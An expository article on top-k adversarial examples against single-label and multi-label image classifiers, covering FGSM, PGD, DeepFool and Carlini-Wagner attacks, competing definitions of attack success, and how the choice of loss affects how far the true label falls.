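# Top-k adversarial examples against single-label and multi-label image classifiers

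## What image classifiers return and how adversarial examples change it

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately computed change that makes an image classifier's answer wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such images, and most of the research since then has dealt with classifiers that give a single answer. Many classifiers instead return several labels, either as a ranked list of guesses about one object or as a set of labels that should all be true of the picture. A top-k adversarial example makes the whole list of k labels wrong, not just the top one.

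### From scores to labels

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. What happens to the logits next depends on what the designer assumes about the picture. A single-label classifier assumes that exactly one class is true. It passes the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ through the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

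which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual reading: $p_i$ is the probability that the image belongs to class $i$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the top-k prediction (the k labels with the highest scores) comes out the same from the logits as from the probabilities. Attackers make use of this and often work on the logits directly.

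A multi-label classifier allows more than one class to be true of an image. It scores each label separately, typically with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which also maps a logit to a number between 0 and 1 but does not depend on the other logits. For example, if a picture of fruit on a table gets the logits 4 for "strawberry", 3 for "apple" and 1 for "bowl", and these are the only classes, softmax turns them into 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (the sum is off by rounding), so "apple" looks unlikely. Sigmoids turn the same logits into 0.98, 0.95 and 0.73, so all three labels look likely.

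A system can turn such scores into several labels in two ways. It can return a fixed number k of labels, or it can return every label whose score passes a preset threshold, so that the number of labels varies from image to image. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, a paper on attacking multi-label systems, point out that the first rule is equivalent to the second with a threshold that is adjusted to keep the number of labels constant. The two rules are still quite different for an attacker. With a threshold of 0.9, the fruit picture loses the label "apple" if its logit falls from 3 to 2, whatever the other scores are. With k fixed at 2, it loses "apple" only if another label overtakes it.

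### Where lists of labels are in use

The practice of scoring a list of labels comes largely from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 classes, and papers that report results "on ImageNet" usually mean this subset. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that labelling every object in over a million pictures would have cost too much, so each image has only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may well contain an apple too, and a program cannot know which of the two the annotators picked. The organisers therefore let each program name five classes and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched the label. They also tried counting only the first class named, which ranked the competitors in the same order, and from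 2012 on they used only the top-5 score.

The 2012 ImageNet dataset has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with secret labels, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Because the test labels are secret, researchers commonly measure attacks on the validation images. Top-5 accuracy on unaltered images was already high by the mid-2010s. Carlini and Wagner used Inception v3, whose five best guesses include the right class 96% of the time.

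Two other collections serve for multi-label work. PASCAL VOC has twenty everyday classes, such as bus, cat, sofa and person. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, describe its classification task as twenty separate questions per picture, each asking whether at least one object of that class is present. MS COCO is larger and more crowded. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 images of ordinary scenes and chose 91 classes, of which the 2014 release covers 80. A COCO picture contains 3.5 classes on average, and only a tenth of the pictures contain just one; in PASCAL VOC more than 60% do. So PASCAL VOC, though formally multi-label, is often close to a single-label problem, and COCO is the harder test of a method that has to deal with several true labels at once. (The true labels are themselves a little soft. Lin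 and colleagues found that even expert annotators often disagreed about whether an object was present.)

Outside the benchmarks, Hu and colleagues name image annotation, document categorisation and web search as applications that return a fixed number of labels. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) adds recommendation systems and the image-recognition services that Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Clarifai have sold over the internet. Google Cloud's label detection service, for instance, has a default of ten results, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and callers can set how many top-scoring results they want. Developers who build on such a service receive a list of labels and may use any of them.

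### How large a perturbation is

The original image $x$ and the perturbation $\delta$ are both long lists of numbers, and their sum $x+\delta$ is the altered image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in total. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Every value in the altered image must stay on that scale for the image to be valid.

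Researchers mostly measure the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A common $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Under this limit, a stored value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. All 150,528 values can change by the full limit at once.

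The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms permit very different perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The one-pixel change far exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. A perturbation that uses that whole limit on a 224 by 224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12. Readers can therefore infer rather little about robustness in one norm from a claim about the other unless they do this arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm tracks human vision exactly, and use them because most earlier work did.

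Rounding is a smaller problem. Attack algorithms treat pixel values as continuous, but a stored image holds whole numbers, so saving the file erases any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent values. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting a success. Even so, in one extreme case they made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

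### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack on a single-label classifier succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the particular wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. An attacker with enough time can turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it for every wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation. When a classifier returns a list of labels, both goals need more precise definitions, because a label can drop from first place and still be on the list.

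Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, which show how each score would respond to a small change in each pixel value. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs, or has no access to the target at all and trains a substitute model. The substitute is useful because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network often fools another. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's access, because the same network can be more accurate in one setting than in the other. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more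 than 64% against black-box ones.

### Four early attacks on the top label

Most attacks on lists of labels derive from four methods published between 2014 and 2017, all of which attack only the first label. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a set perturbation size. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

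**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take a single step. Training a network means lowering a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right),$$

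where $y$ is the true label. Their argument for why something so crude works is that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so a tiny $\varepsilon$ adds up to a large effect when $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands. The paper's best-known picture is a panda that becomes a "gibbon" at $\varepsilon = 0.007$. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still reproduces it, with the network's confidence at 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon. (That 0.007 is one step of an 8-bit image on the network's own internal scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 a step is about 0.004, so it pays to check the scale before comparing budgets.)

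**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$, and after each step it moves the image back inside the permitted region around the original:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started the search from random points in that region to see how much the starting point mattered. They ran it 100,000 times on each of five example images, and the final losses for a given image and network clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental and limited to the networks they tried, and they acknowledge that rare, much worse perturbations could exist.

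**DeepFool.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from geometry. If the classifier were linear, a flat boundary would separate the current class $c$ from each rival class $i$, and the distance to it would be the gap between the two scores divided by how fast that gap changes:

$$d_i = \frac{|f_i(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_i\|_2}, \qquad w_i = \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_c(x).$$

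DeepFool computes this distance for every rival, picks the rival $l$ with the smallest one, and steps straight to that boundary:

$$r = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l.$$

The nearest boundary need not belong to the second-ranked class. If a class trails by 3 points and the gap closes at a rate of 10, its boundary is at distance 0.3. That is closer than the boundary of a class that trails by 2 points with a gap closing at a rate of 4, which is at distance 0.5. Real networks are nonlinear, so DeepFool recomputes the boundaries after each step until the label changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but its perturbations are much smaller than FGSM's. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, they averaged 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool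 stops as soon as any other class overtakes the true label, which usually leaves the true label in second place.

**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** Carlini and Wagner turn the search into an optimisation problem with two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one for failure to reach the target class $t$. In the $\ell_2$ version the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right),$$

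where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With $\kappa = 0$ the second term vanishes once the target's logit has caught up with all the others, and from then on only the size of the perturbation matters; a larger $\kappa$ makes the attack push for a clear lead. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, with twenty trial values and up to 10,000 gradient steps for each, so the attack is slow. They built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and they succeeded on every image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still describes the attack as a stronger benchmark for defences than FGSM.

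### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training means computing adversarial examples during training, often with PGD, and teaching the network to label them correctly. It is an empirical defence, so, as Cohen and colleagues observe, we can say at most that a specific attack failed to change a prediction.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier returns the class that the original returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Cohen and colleagues proved that this class stays the same for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below a certified radius. The radius grows with the amount of noise and with the most frequent class's lead over the runner-up.

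## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

A list of labels can be wrong in many more ways than a single label, and researchers often use the same name for different outcomes. For example, "targeted top-k success" can mean that one wrong label appears in the list or that the attacker's labels fill the whole list.

### Goals when one label is true

Write $x'$ for the altered image, $T_k(x')$ for the set of k labels with the highest scores, and $r_c(x')$ for the rank of class $c$, counting from 1. If the true label is $y$, the attacker can aim for any of these:

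- **Changing the top label:** $r_y(x') > 1$.
- **Exclusion from the top k:** $r_y(x') > k$, so the true label is not in the list.
- **Target set:** $T_k(x') = A$, where $A$ is a set of k wrong labels that the attacker chose.
- **Ordered top-k:** $r_{a_i}(x') = i$ for $i = 1, \dots, k$, so the attacker's labels $a_1, \dots, a_k$ appear in the attacker's order.

Each goal implies those above it. A list with the target labels in the right order also contains the right set. If wrong labels fill the list, $y$ is not in it, and if $y$ is not in the list, it cannot be first. For k above 1, none of the reverse implications holds. The goals also differ in how many ranked lists satisfy them. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and k = 5, about 985 trillion ranked lists satisfy exclusion, 120 satisfy a given target set, and one satisfies an ordered goal.

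An attack that excludes the true label from the top k labels also succeeds for every smaller k, but not necessarily for a larger one. For example, a true label in fourth place is outside the top three but inside the top five. Minimum-norm attacks tend to leave the true label just outside the top k, because they stop as soon as they succeed. Tursynbek and colleagues ran such an attack with k = 3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digit the network originally recognised left the top three on 99.9% of the images, but it left the top five on only 9%.

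Success at placing a target set of labels in the top k does not carry over to shorter lists. If an attacker's five target labels fill the top five, any three of them could come first, unless the attack also specifies their order.

### Goals when several labels are true

For a multi-label classifier, the single label $y$ becomes a set $Y$ of true labels. *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* states the usual untargeted goal as $Y \cap T_k(x') = \emptyset$, so every true label must leave the top-$k$ list. A much weaker goal is $Y \not\subseteq T_k(x')$, which requires at least one true label to leave.

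*GSBA$^K$* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores. It describes the untargeted goal as moving the true labels out of the top k, but its formula for success only requires that at least one true label be missing from the top k. In its multi-label setting, $Y$ consists of the k labels that the classifier originally returned, so removing any one of them would satisfy the formula. Its gradient search uses the stricter condition that the k-th best false label must outscore the best true label, which leaves no true label in the top k. Its targeted goal is a target set in the sense above, with all k labels drawn from outside $Y$.

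An attacker may also want only to remove one true label or add one false one. Against a system with a threshold, the attacker can require that only that label cross it. With fixed k, the closest equivalent is a single swap, because another label replaces any that leaves the list.

*When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of the attack for fixed k. It must remove chosen true labels from the top k while keeping as many of the other true labels there as possible. In one example, "cat" disappears while "table" and "chair" stay. Keeping the other labels is meant to help the attack escape notice, because an operator who tracks precision at k (the share of the k returned labels that are true) would probably spot an image for which every label was wrong. Since removal is a hard constraint and keeping the other labels is only an objective, a tester should report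 the two results separately.

Related labels complicate the requirement that an attack leave non-target labels unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, show an attack that turns off "bicycle" but leaves "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" on. This attack succeeds if the other labels were meant to stay unchanged, but a program that looks for wheeled vehicles will still detect one.

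### Turning single images into rates

Tursynbek and colleagues measure exclusion with a fooling rate at k. For $N$ images it is

$$\mathrm{FR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \notin T_k(x_i')\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's own top label for the unaltered image and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, use an attack success rate at k, which compares the list with the ground-truth label instead.

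The choice matters when the network makes mistakes without any attack. If it leaves the right class out of its top five on 5% of ordinary images, a perturbation that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 5% at k = 5 and a fooling rate of zero. The fooling rate, however, can count a correction as a success. If the network mistakes an apple for a strawberry, an attack that pushes "strawberry" out of the list and puts "apple" first counts as having fooled it. The two rates agree if the tester uses only images that the network classifies correctly, as Reza and colleagues do.

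For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues count a success when a single target class is anywhere in the top k. This gets easier as k grows, whereas keeping the true class out of the top k gets harder. Filling the top k with a chosen set of target classes also gets harder, since there are more places to fill, so two papers can report "targeted" success at k = 10 for tasks of very different difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe an untargeted success as a true-class rank "larger than or equal to" k, which only makes sense if ranks start at 0. If ranks start at 1, every image would be a success at k = 1, so the condition has to be a rank greater than k.

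Zhang and colleagues also propose the interest class rank, which is the true class's rank after an untargeted attack, or the target class's rank after a targeted one. For a single image, this rank shows whether the attack succeeded at every k, but the average rank over many images is not enough to recover the success rate at each k. True-class ranks of 1 and 39 have the same average as ranks of 20 and 20, but at k = 10 the first pair contains one success and the second contains two. In an untargeted test, the average rank equals 1 plus the sum of the attack success rates at all values of k, so it can be computed from those rates.

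### One photograph, many verdicts

In a made-up example, a classifier that knows six labels classifies a photograph of a person walking a dog and returns its top three labels. Before the attack, it ranks the labels dog, person, bicycle, car, chair, cat. After the attack, the order is person, car, chair, dog, bicycle, cat, so the returned labels change from dog, person and bicycle to person, car and chair. The true label is "dog" if the dataset allows one label per image, but both "dog" and "person" are true if it allows several.

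| Goal or measure | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **One true label: dog** | | |
| Change the top label | "Person" is first | Success |
| Exclusion at k = 3 | "Dog" is fourth | Success |
| Exclusion at k = 4 | "Dog" is fourth | Failure |
| Target set {car, chair, person} | These three fill the list | Success |
| Ordered goal: car, chair, person | "Person" comes first, not third | Failure |
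| Single target "car" at k = 1 | "Car" is second | Failure |
| Single target "car" at k = 3 | "Car" is second | Success |
| Fooling rate at 3 | The original top label has left the list | Counts as 1 |
| Interest class rank, untargeted | "Dog" is fourth | 4 |
| **Two true labels: dog and person** | | |
| Remove every true label | "Person" survives | Failure |
| Remove at least one true label | "Dog" has gone | Success |
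| Remove "dog", keep "person" | Both happened | Success |
| Add "car" | "Car" is in the list | Success |
| Add "car", keep both true labels | "Dog" has gone | Failure |

### A score that true labels can survive

Hu and colleagues judge their attacks on multi-label classifiers with a label consistency score. A list is consistent with the true labels if it contains all of them or if it contains nothing else, and an attack succeeds when neither holds:

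$$Y \not\subseteq T_k(x') \quad\text{and}\quad T_k(x') \not\subseteq Y.$$

This is a sensible way to judge ordinary predictions, because the number of true labels varies between images while k is fixed. When k is 3, an image may have two true labels or five, so the two sets cannot always match exactly. But it is a lax test of an attack. The dog photograph counts as a success because neither {dog, person} nor {person, car, chair} contains the other, even though the classifier's first answer, "person", is a true label.

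The constraint that Hu and colleagues build into the attack is stricter than the score because it requires every true label to leave the list. They wrongly call the two equivalent. If no true label is left, neither the list nor the set of true labels can contain the other, so meeting the constraint implies success on the score. The reverse holds only for pictures with a single true label. They also state that success at k implies success at any smaller k, which is true of the constraint but not of the score. With k = 1, the dog photograph's list is just {person}, which is a true label, so the attack fails on the score.

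Su and colleagues criticise the score for treating unequal results as equal. If the true labels are 2, 3 and 4, the lists {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 4} both count as full successes, although the first still contains two true labels and the second only one. They propose a graded measure of failure, $|Y \cap T_k(x')| / \min(|Y|, k)$, which is 2/3 for the first list, 1/3 for the second and 1/2 for the dog photograph. They make the same criticism of an all-or-nothing measure of side effects, which gives an attack the full penalty whether it disturbs one unrelated label or all of them.

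Su and colleagues probably computed their success rates with a better definition of success than the one they print. They define success as the consistency score and also report graded success, which is 1 minus the average graded failure. By the printed definition, success can never be lower than graded success, because an attack that removes only some of the true labels gets at most partial credit on the graded measure but may get full credit on the consistency score. Yet in their comparison of untargeted attacks, success is lower than graded success in every entry but one, where the difference is 0.02 points. For FGSM on COCO with k = 3, success is 18.1% and graded success is 51.6%. They most likely counted an attack as successful only if it removed every true label, which would produce this pattern. Anyone who programs the printed formula will get higher numbers, especially for weak attacks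 that remove only some true labels.

The formula that Hu and colleagues give for targeted success depends on what happens to the true labels, not on whether the target labels appear in the list. An attack meant to fill the list with "bicycle", "chair" and "cat" would count as a success even if the list contained three other wrong labels. A reader needs further evidence, such as the lists themselves, to know whether the target labels replaced the true ones.

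### Choosing a goal from how people use the labels

What counts as a successful attack depends on how the classifier's output is used. If a program reads only the first label, changing that label is enough. If a photo library stores the top k labels for each picture, the attacker must remove every true label from those k to stop people from finding the picture under any of them. If a filter blocks any picture labelled "weapon", the attacker needs to remove only that label to get a picture through, or add it to get a harmless picture blocked. The order of the labels matters if the system treats positions differently, as in a shop that shows products for the first label at the top of the page. If staff monitor accuracy, the attacker may also need to keep the remaining labels correct, as in the version by Sun and colleagues.

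A tester should start with the easiest goal that would do harm. An attack that achieves a harder goal also achieves any easier goals it implies, but those easier goals may still be achievable when the harder one is not. For example, a classifier that withstands every ordered attack may still stop predicting the true label under a much smaller perturbation.

### Why average perturbation sizes can mislead

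Papers usually report the average perturbation size alongside the success rate, and many treat a smaller average as better. Hu and colleagues average over successful attacks only. Suppose that attack A succeeds on four images with perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 10, while attack B succeeds on the first three with perturbations of size 2, 3 and 4 and fails on the fourth. A's average is 4 and B's is 3, although A did better on every image.

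The same distortion can appear when a tester scores one attack more strictly. If only A's two smallest perturbations still count as successes at a larger k, the average size of its successful perturbations falls from 4 to 1.5, although the perturbations have not changed.

Su and colleagues average the perturbation size over all images, including those where the attack fails. This avoids selecting only the successes, but it favors attacks that make small perturbations even if they rarely succeed. In their tests on PASCAL VOC with k = 3, a variant of FGSM with momentum had the smallest average perturbation size, 0.32, but succeeded on only 17% of the images. Their own attack averaged 0.49 and succeeded on 97%.

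Attacks with unequal success rates can sometimes still be compared. Tursynbek and colleagues compare their attack, which has 100% success against the top five on ImageNet, with FGSM at a perturbation size that changes the top label on about 90% of images. Their perturbations average 0.61% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 0.95% for FGSM. FGSM has the easier goal and still fails on about a tenth of the images, so the advantage of their attack is real. On MNIST, with k = 3, their attack has the larger average perturbation, 67% compared with 56%, but it also achieved more, so the two attacks cannot be ranked from these figures.

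A fairer comparison keeps the goal and the set of images the same and plots the success rate against the allowed perturbation size. If a single number is needed, the median perturbation size works, with failures counted as infinitely large, provided that the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

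## Why a test on the top label is not enough

Testers usually count an attack as successful once the classifier's top label is wrong. This count is a poor measure of how the attack affects the top k labels. Minimum-norm attacks stop as soon as the top label changes, which usually leaves the true label in second place. Fixed-budget attacks continue past that point, but how far the true label falls depends on the loss they maximise. Two losses can change the top label equally often while the true label's rank differs by hundreds of places between them.

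### Minimum-norm attacks stop at the nearest boundary

Take a linear classifier with three classes and an image with only two pixel values. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes an attacker makes to those values, and suppose the true class leads its two rivals by the margins

$$f_1 = 1 + x_1, \qquad f_2 = 1 - 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2.$$

At the origin, where the image is unaltered, both margins are 1. Each margin changes at a rate of 1 along its own gradient, so both boundaries are at distance 1. DeepFool has to pick one of them. If it picks the first, it moves to $(-1, 0)$, where $f_1$ is zero and $f_2$ has grown to 1.6. Its small overshoot then puts the first rival ahead, leaving the true class second, with a larger lead over the other rival than before the attack.

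The second margin grew because the two gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, point in partly opposite directions, so a step towards one boundary is a step away from the other. To remove the true label from the top two, the attacker must bring both margins below zero. The nearest point where both reach zero is $(-1, -2)$, at a distance of about 2.24, so the attack needs a perturbation more than twice as large as DeepFool's. For this reason, Tursynbek and colleagues designed their attack, kFool, to approach several boundaries at once.

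Gradients that agree make the larger goal easier to reach, but they don't change where DeepFool stops. If the second margin were $1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, the same step would cut it to 0.4, so the true class would still be ahead of the second rival. In any linear classifier, no boundary is closer to the image than the one DeepFool steps to, so when the image gets there, the true class still leads or ties with every other rival. It can drop to third place only if the 2% overshoot crosses another boundary. Real networks aren't linear, but DeepFool's last steps are usually short enough for the linear approximation to be a good guide.

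Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measured how far attacks pushed the original label down the ranking on 10,000 ImageNet images that four networks classified correctly. DeepFool never pushed it below third place, and in almost all cases only swapped the top two labels. Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack gave similar results, but these depend more on the settings, which they chose to keep its average perturbation comparable to those of the other attacks. A higher learning rate pushed the label further down but visibly distorted the images.

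The new top label is often closely related to the old one. In one example, DeepFool changes the label from "mixing bowl" to "eggnog", a drink that the training photographs usually show in a bowl. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and attacks computed for a particular image often replace one breed with another. Someone who reads the whole ranked list of labels would see the right breed directly below the wrong one.

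### A larger budget carries some images further

Tursynbek and colleagues measured fooling rates at several values of k for DeepFool and FGSM. As in their comparison of perturbation sizes, they tuned FGSM to change the first label on about 90% of images. This convention comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool the network on some images even with a very large perturbation.

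| k | DeepFool | FGSM on MNIST | FGSM on CIFAR-10 | Random order of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 0% | 22% | 66% | 70% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 53% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 44% | 50% |

The last column gives calculated rates, assuming the original label is equally likely to land anywhere in the list. The CIFAR-10 rates are close to these, so the perturbation has removed most of the evidence for the original label. On MNIST most of that evidence remains, but a test at k = 1 alone would show almost no difference between the two datasets.

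The likely reason is the size of the perturbation budget relative to what a top-label attack needs. On average, the FGSM perturbation had 1.7 times the $\ell_2$ norm of DeepFool's on MNIST and 29 times on CIFAR-10. An attack that goes so far past the nearest decision boundary can cross others, even though FGSM doesn't look for them. The two datasets also differ in their images and networks, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

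DeepFool stops once the true label is no longer ranked first, so its zeros do not show that the network's top two labels are robust. To measure how much perturbation the top-two list can withstand, a tester has to run an attack that continues until the true label is no longer in it.

### The loss determines how far the label falls

Zhang and colleagues use a three-class example to explain why the choice of loss still matters when an attacker has a fixed budget and uses all of it. The classes are A, B and C, and the true class is A. The logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. They compare the directions in which the losses push the logits. This is a simplification, since an attacker can only change pixels and not the logits directly, but it shows how the losses differ.

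Besides a loss that aims at the least likely class, they compare these three, written here for $m$ classes with true class $y$:

- **Carlini-Wagner loss:** $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, the highest wrong logit minus the true one. Here it serves only as a loss inside a fixed-budget attack, so the attack does not stop at the boundary.
- **Cross-entropy:** $-\log p_y$, the usual training loss for single-label classifiers.
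- **Relative cross-entropy:** the cross-entropy for the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. Zhang and colleagues propose this one.

Relative cross-entropy is simpler than its definition suggests. The cross-entropy for class $i$ is $-z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the logarithm is the same for every class, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

$$L_{\mathrm{RCE}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i - z_y,$$

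the average logit minus the true logit. Maximising it lowers the true class relative to all the others, whichever of them happens to be in second place.

The gradients for the three-class example show the contrast. The last two columns give the initial rate at which A's lead over each rival shrinks, per unit of distance the logits move.

| Loss | Gradient for A, B, C | Lead over B shrinks by | Lead over C shrinks by |
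|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | −1, 1, 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36, 0.29, 0.07 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

A's logit is 0.8 above B's and 2.2 above C's. Along the Carlini-Wagner direction, A falls behind B after the logits have moved 0.57 units and behind C after 3.11. With relative cross-entropy, A falls behind B slightly later, at 0.65, but behind C much earlier, at 1.80. The Carlini-Wagner loss therefore changes the top label fastest but is slow to push A below both B and C. The cross-entropy direction starts between these two and changes as the probabilities change.

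Zhang and colleagues draw this example on the plane where the three logits add up to zero. On that plane, the relative cross-entropy direction points directly away from class A. They found that the logits of trained networks also add up to almost exactly zero, on both ordinary and adversarial images. For ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, the average sum was 0.01, although the absolute values of the 1,000 logits added up to about 1,830. Zhang and colleagues have no clear explanation for the zero sum, but they suspect it is related to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whose entries also add up to zero.

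The assumption is fairly harmless for a softmax classifier, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking. Applying it to a multi-label classifier would be risky, because there the same change alters every score and can move labels across a threshold.

### One dial connects the three losses

An attacker can make cross-entropy behave like either of the other two losses by dividing all logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A smaller $T$ increases the differences between classes. With $T = 8$, the probabilities in the example become 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the gradient points along (−0.62, 0.34, 0.28), close to the direction for relative cross-entropy. With $T = 1/8$, nearly all the probability not assigned to A goes to B, and the direction is almost exactly (−1, 1, 0), as with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The gradient's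 length doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

Zhang and colleagues prove both limits and confirm the trend on ResNet-50, where the true class ended at a mean rank of 347 with $T = 1/8$, 753 with the ordinary $T = 1$, and 999.6 with $T = 8$. A tester with a cross-entropy attack can make it much more damaging to long lists by raising $T$, which takes a one-line code change.

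### The same top-label success with very different ranks

In the main white-box experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255. All three losses changed the top label on every image. The true class ended at a mean rank of 391 with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with relative cross-entropy, which means it came last on every image. With a budget of 4/255, all three losses still changed the top label on every image, and the mean ranks were 277, 629 and 1,000, respectively.

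The figure of 391 needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues list a mean rank of only 56 for the Carlini-Wagner loss in the temperature experiment, and they don't explain the difference. The order of the three losses is the same with either figure, but the size of the gap changes.

An earlier experiment supports this order. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, ran PGD with different losses, giving each five steps within 4/255. On VGG-16, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss each changed the predicted label on 99.9% of images, but the original label fell to an average rank of 308 with cross-entropy and only 29 with the Carlini-Wagner loss. On ResNet-152 the averages were 247 and 22. An adversarially trained Inception v3 showed a similar gap, with averages of 282 and 39, so the gap isn't limited to undefended networks.

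Ganeshan and colleagues also recorded the new top label's rank before the attack. On VGG-16, that rank averaged 57 with cross-entropy and 6 with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is again consistent with an attack that moves toward the nearest rival class. Aiming at a very distant class did not solve the problem. When they had PGD raise the class that the network considered least likely, the new top label on ResNet-152 came from an average rank of 594, but the old label fell only to 90, much less than with ordinary cross-entropy. An attack can therefore put an absurd label first while leaving the rest of the ranking fairly sensible.

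In the first few steps, relative cross-entropy changes the top label on fewer images than ordinary cross-entropy does, as the three-class example suggests. This is because it doesn't take into account that one competing class is closer than the rest. A tester who can run only a few steps and cares only about the top label might reasonably prefer ordinary cross-entropy.

### What carries over to another network

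Zhang and colleagues then ran the images they had computed on ResNet-50 through networks they had not attacked. The results for DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, look almost identical at k = 1.

| Loss | Top-label success, basic attack | Mean rank of true class, basic attack | Top-label success, improved attack | Mean rank of true class, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
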